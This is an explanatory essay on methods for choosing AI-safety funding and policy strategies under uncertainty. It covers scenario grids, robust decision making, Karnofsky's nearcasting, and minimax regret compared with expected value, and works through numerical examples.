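Foundations and governments often have to act before they have an integrated model they trust. Several methods aim to help them choose without first agreeing on how likely each combination of circumstances is. Most test a plan in many different futures, while one, nearcasting, examines a single future closely.

### Test the strategies first, then forecast

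In scenario planning, strategists test a plan in several plausible futures instead of preparing only for the most likely one. Corin Katzke, who helped design the grid of timelines against alignment difficulty, argues for this approach in a post for Convergence Analysis. Because AI forecasts have a poor record, Katzke thinks strategists should use scenarios to find out which questions are worth forecasting. They don't need a forecast if one plan is best in every scenario, but if a plan works in some scenarios and fails in others, they need to know which group is more likely.

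Katzke builds nine scenarios by combining three cases from the economist Anton Korinek (AGI in about five years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual) with Anthropic's three cases for alignment. The foundation with a two-year and a fifteen-year project could write the better project in each cell. These entries are only illustrative:

| | AGI in about 5 years | AGI in about 20 years | Business as usual |
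|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about alignment | Two-year project | Two-year project | Two-year project |
| Intermediate | Two-year project | Fifteen-year project | Fifteen-year project |
| Pessimistic | Neither | Fifteen-year project | Fifteen-year project |

The foundation needs to know whether today's techniques are nearly enough and whether AGI is closer to five years away or 20. The last two columns are the same, so its choice doesn't depend on whether AGI will take 20 years or much longer. Much of the disagreement between forecasters is irrelevant to this choice.

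The arrival date also makes no difference in the top row, and separate studies of timing and alignment would not reveal this interaction. Neither project would help in the pessimistic five-year cell, so the foundation might look for a third, such as preparing ways to delay AI.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computers to test plans in far more futures than people could examine by hand. Lempert and Popper trace it to work they began at RAND in the early 1990s. They look for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens, rather than the best action under one forecast. Lempert (2025) argues in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous on problems like climate change.

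Lempert (2020) describes the analysis as working backwards, because it starts with a strategy and then searches for the futures in which that strategy fails. The process has five steps:

1. The people involved agree on what they want to achieve, what they could do and which uncertainties affect the result.
2. Analysts use a model to calculate how each plan would do in thousands or even millions of futures.
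3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers weigh the harm from those failures against the cost of avoiding them.
5. They revise the plan or add new futures, and repeat the process.

Lempert (2021) illustrates the steps with a water-quality plan for Los Angeles. The question was whether this expensive plan would still meet its goals as the climate changed, and what the city could do if it didn't.

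In a hypothetical example, a funder plans to train 200 safety researchers, who will start work in five years. The funder tests this plan in 200 futures, covering every combination of 20 AI arrival times (1 to 20 years from now, in one-year steps) and 10 amounts of work needed to make AI safe (200 to 2,000 researcher-years, in steps of 200). The plan succeeds if the researchers finish the work by the time AI arrives.

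It succeeds in 105 futures and fails in 95. It fails in all 50 futures in which AI arrives within five years, because nobody has started work. In the other 45 failures, AI arrives after 6 to 14 years and the problem is too large to finish in time. More trainees would help with those 45 but not with the first 50.

The funder could therefore add work on an international agreement under which countries would delay AI by five years, but only if they saw a warning that its arrival was imminent. If the agreement held, the plan would succeed in 15 of the 50 early futures. In a 2003 book for RAND on global sustainability, Lempert, Popper and Steven Bankes similarly found that no fixed strategy was robust, and explored near-term milestones instead.

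The funder still needs a model, in this case a rule that connects the number of researchers to the work they finish. Robust decision making lets people start without a joint distribution, but they still need equations. If experts disagree about the equations, analysts can run the test with each version. For example, a funder could test a plan against the dates that the AI Futures Model gives for steady and for accelerating growth in time horizons.

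### Uses in AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies the whole process to an AI policy. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues in general terms for applying such methods to AI. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* proposes using existing software to generate thousands of scenarios and designing policies that can adapt to them. Its author had not yet seen any computational modelling of this kind in AI governance. Gan's paper on risk ceilings comes close to the third step, since he works out how productive safety research must be for a policy to work as promised. But he does this for one uncertain input, whereas robust decision making searches for combinations of several.

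*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making to governments preparing for AI emergencies. American and British officials already work out which capabilities they would need in various national disasters. If they did the same for a broad set of AI scenarios, the list would be much longer than they could afford. The paper suggests prioritizing capabilities that are valuable in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. Governments would repeat the exercise regularly, and whenever events crossed a warning point agreed in advance. Otherwise, the paper warns, they may react to whichever risk is getting attention.

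RAND has also tested responses to AI crises with people instead of simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and participants face an acute threat to American security or the economy that is also a sign of approaching transformative AI. Rich Girven reports that RAND ran 52 of these two-hour sessions in a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Players can invent responses that a modeller would not have thought of, but 52 sessions are far too few to show which combinations of conditions make a policy fail.

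Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on plausible, serious scenarios that nobody has prepared for well, partly because preparations for difficult scenarios often work in easier ones too. Better security at AI companies is probably an example, since it is useful whether AI arrives early or late. The choice between a race and a moratorium in Martin's grid is different, because preparing for hard alignment means giving something up if alignment turns out to be easy.

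### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, proposed nearcasting in 2022. In a nearcast, strategists assume that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and work out what people should do. This fixes many parameters at once, so strategists can look up which companies lead, how they train their systems and which laws apply to them, instead of forecasting all this for 2040.

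In one nearcast, Karnofsky imagined a leading company, Magma, that expected it could build transformative AI within about a year by training it with human feedback. Magma had six months to two years to take precautions before anyone else was likely to deploy such a system. Karnofsky worked through what the company could do in that time, such as using some AI systems to check others. Greenblatt's Plan C covers a similar situation.

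A nearcast is concrete enough for people to criticise each step, and they can use it as a starting point for asking how a later world would differ. But it specifies only what people can observe. Alignment difficulty is as uncertain in a nearcast as anywhere else, so Magma can't be sure its precautions are enough. Nearcasts also go out of date, and Karnofsky wrote about Magma before ChatGPT's release.

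The value of a nearcast also depends on how well its advice works if AI arrives later than it assumes. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and following the advice removes 10 points of risk if it does and 2 points if it doesn't. The expected benefit is 3.6 points (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2), of which 1.6 come from later arrival, which the nearcast doesn't describe.

### Least regret and highest expected value

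A planner who doesn't trust any probabilities can still compare regrets. An action's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the best result any available action would have achieved in that future. A planner who follows the minimax regret rule chooses the action whose largest regret, across all the futures considered, is smallest.

In the following invented example, a funder can pay for a quick project, a slow project that takes more than five years, or a mixture of the two. The benefits are in points of risk removed, and early arrival means within five years:

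| | Benefit if AI arrives early | Benefit if AI arrives late | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret | Expected benefit with a 20% chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 12 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Slow project | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Mixture | 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The mixture has the smallest maximum regret, but the slow project has the highest expected benefit. The two rules lead to different choices because minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. If the chance of early arrival fell to 1%, the slow project's expected benefit would rise to 9.9 points, but a planner who followed the regret rule would still choose the mixture and get 7.

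Toby Ord objects to letting regret guide such choices. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the full version of his July 2026 interview, he imagines spending three and a half years on a book, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, but he thinks the book might still have been the right choice given what he knew when he started. He says people avoid slow projects partly because they don't want to feel like "a chump", and that no textbook on rationality recommends deciding that way.

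Ord criticises the fear of starting something and finishing too late. Decision theory textbooks discuss minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, but it also counts the regret of never having started. Suppose a quick project achieves 1 point whenever AI arrives, and a slow one achieves nothing if AI arrives early and 10 points if it arrives late. The largest regret is 9 points for the quick project and 1 for the slow one, so the rule favours the slow project, as Ord would. His criticism applies to the formal rule only in cases like the one in the table, where finishing too late would waste a large opportunity.

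Ord suggests listing the projects that people would wish somebody had started if AI turned out to be 10 or 15 years away, a regret he thinks they tend to overlook. One example is the work of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on a different approach to alignment that might offer stronger guarantees. If governments one day consider a treaty to delay superintelligence, they may be more willing to sign it if they expect to get AI's benefits later by a safer route. If nobody has done the groundwork by then, they may decide against a delay.

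The best defence of minimax regret is that planners may have no single probability to use. Suppose a funder has to choose between Ord's 20% and Greenblatt's 50% as the chance of early arrival, ignoring the difference between their milestones. At 20% the slow project is best, and at 50% the quick one is. These are the losses compared with the best choice:

| | Loss if 20% is right | Loss if 50% is right |
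|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 3.2 points | 0 |
| Slow project | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Mixture | 1 point | 0.5 points |

A committee that included both Ord and Greenblatt could therefore accept the mixture without settling their disagreement. Lempert presents this as an aim of robust decision making, in which people try to agree on a decision without first agreeing on its assumptions.

But expected value can support the same compromise. If the funder thinks the two estimates are equally plausible, the chance of early arrival is 35%, and the mixture has the highest expected benefit (7 points, versus 6.5 for the slow project and about 6.2 for the quick one). The regret rule's recommendation differs only if the funder refuses to weigh the estimates at all, or weighs them very unevenly. A funder who has good reason to trust Ord's figure should choose the slow project.

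Another defect of the rule is that adding an option the funder would not choose can change its recommendation. Suppose the funder considers a fourth option, an emergency campaign that would remove 20 points of risk if AI arrives early and none if it arrives late. The largest regrets become 8 for the quick project, 20 for the slow one, 13 for the mixture and 10 for the campaign. The rule now recommends the quick project instead of the mixture, although the funder has learned nothing new about either. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the slow project still has the highest expected benefit.

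### The judgements that remain

All of these methods require someone to choose which futures to consider. The plan to train 200 researchers succeeds in 105 of 200 futures, but this doesn't mean it has a 52.5% chance of success, because nobody has claimed that the futures are equally likely. If the funder had considered only arrival within ten years, the plan would have succeeded in 15 of 100 futures. With arrival dates up to 40 years away, it would have succeeded in 305 of 400. The plan fails under the same conditions each time, but the choice of futures can make it look very risky or fairly safe.

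The right set of futures also depends on who is choosing. Katzke points out that one actor may be able to change a circumstance that is fixed for another. A foundation might treat international safety standards as part of the scenario, whereas governments can decide whether to adopt them.

Someone also has to score the outcomes. Katzke thinks a "theory of victory", an account of how humanity avoids catastrophe, may be more useful for this than a list of disasters, because it is easier to plan to reach one outcome than to avoid many. But people have proposed very different theories of victory. In one, countries jointly monitor AI development and enforce limits on it. In another, the United States uses its influence to stop unsafe development elsewhere. Sharing sensitive technology with China to verify an agreement might count as progress under one theory and a setback under the other.

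The score also depends on the period it covers. Katzke would like a theory of victory to keep reducing the risk, because even a 1% annual chance of catastrophe adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk started at 1% but fell by a tenth each year, the century's total would be about 10%. Over the first ten years, the total would be about 10% with constant risk and 6% with falling risk. A planner who looked only at that decade might choose the strategy with constant risk if it were slightly cheaper.

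Finally, people have to decide which failures they will tolerate. One principle that Lempert (2015) lists for this kind of analysis is to use computers to help people discuss a decision, "not to dictate conclusions". In the training example, the delay agreement turns 15 failures into successes. Suppose the agreement would remove 20 points of risk in those 15 futures, but preparing it uses money that could have removed 1 point of risk elsewhere. Preparing it is worth the money only if the chance that one of those futures occurs is above 5%.

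In all 15, AI arrives within five years and alignment takes at most 1,000 researcher-years. Ord estimates a 20% chance that AI arrives that early. If alignment would be that easy in half of those cases, the chance of both is 10%, and the agreement is worth preparing. If early arrival usually comes with hard alignment, and alignment would be that easy in only a fifth of those cases, the chance of both is 4%, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The funder still needs a joint probability, but only for this group of futures rather than for all 200.
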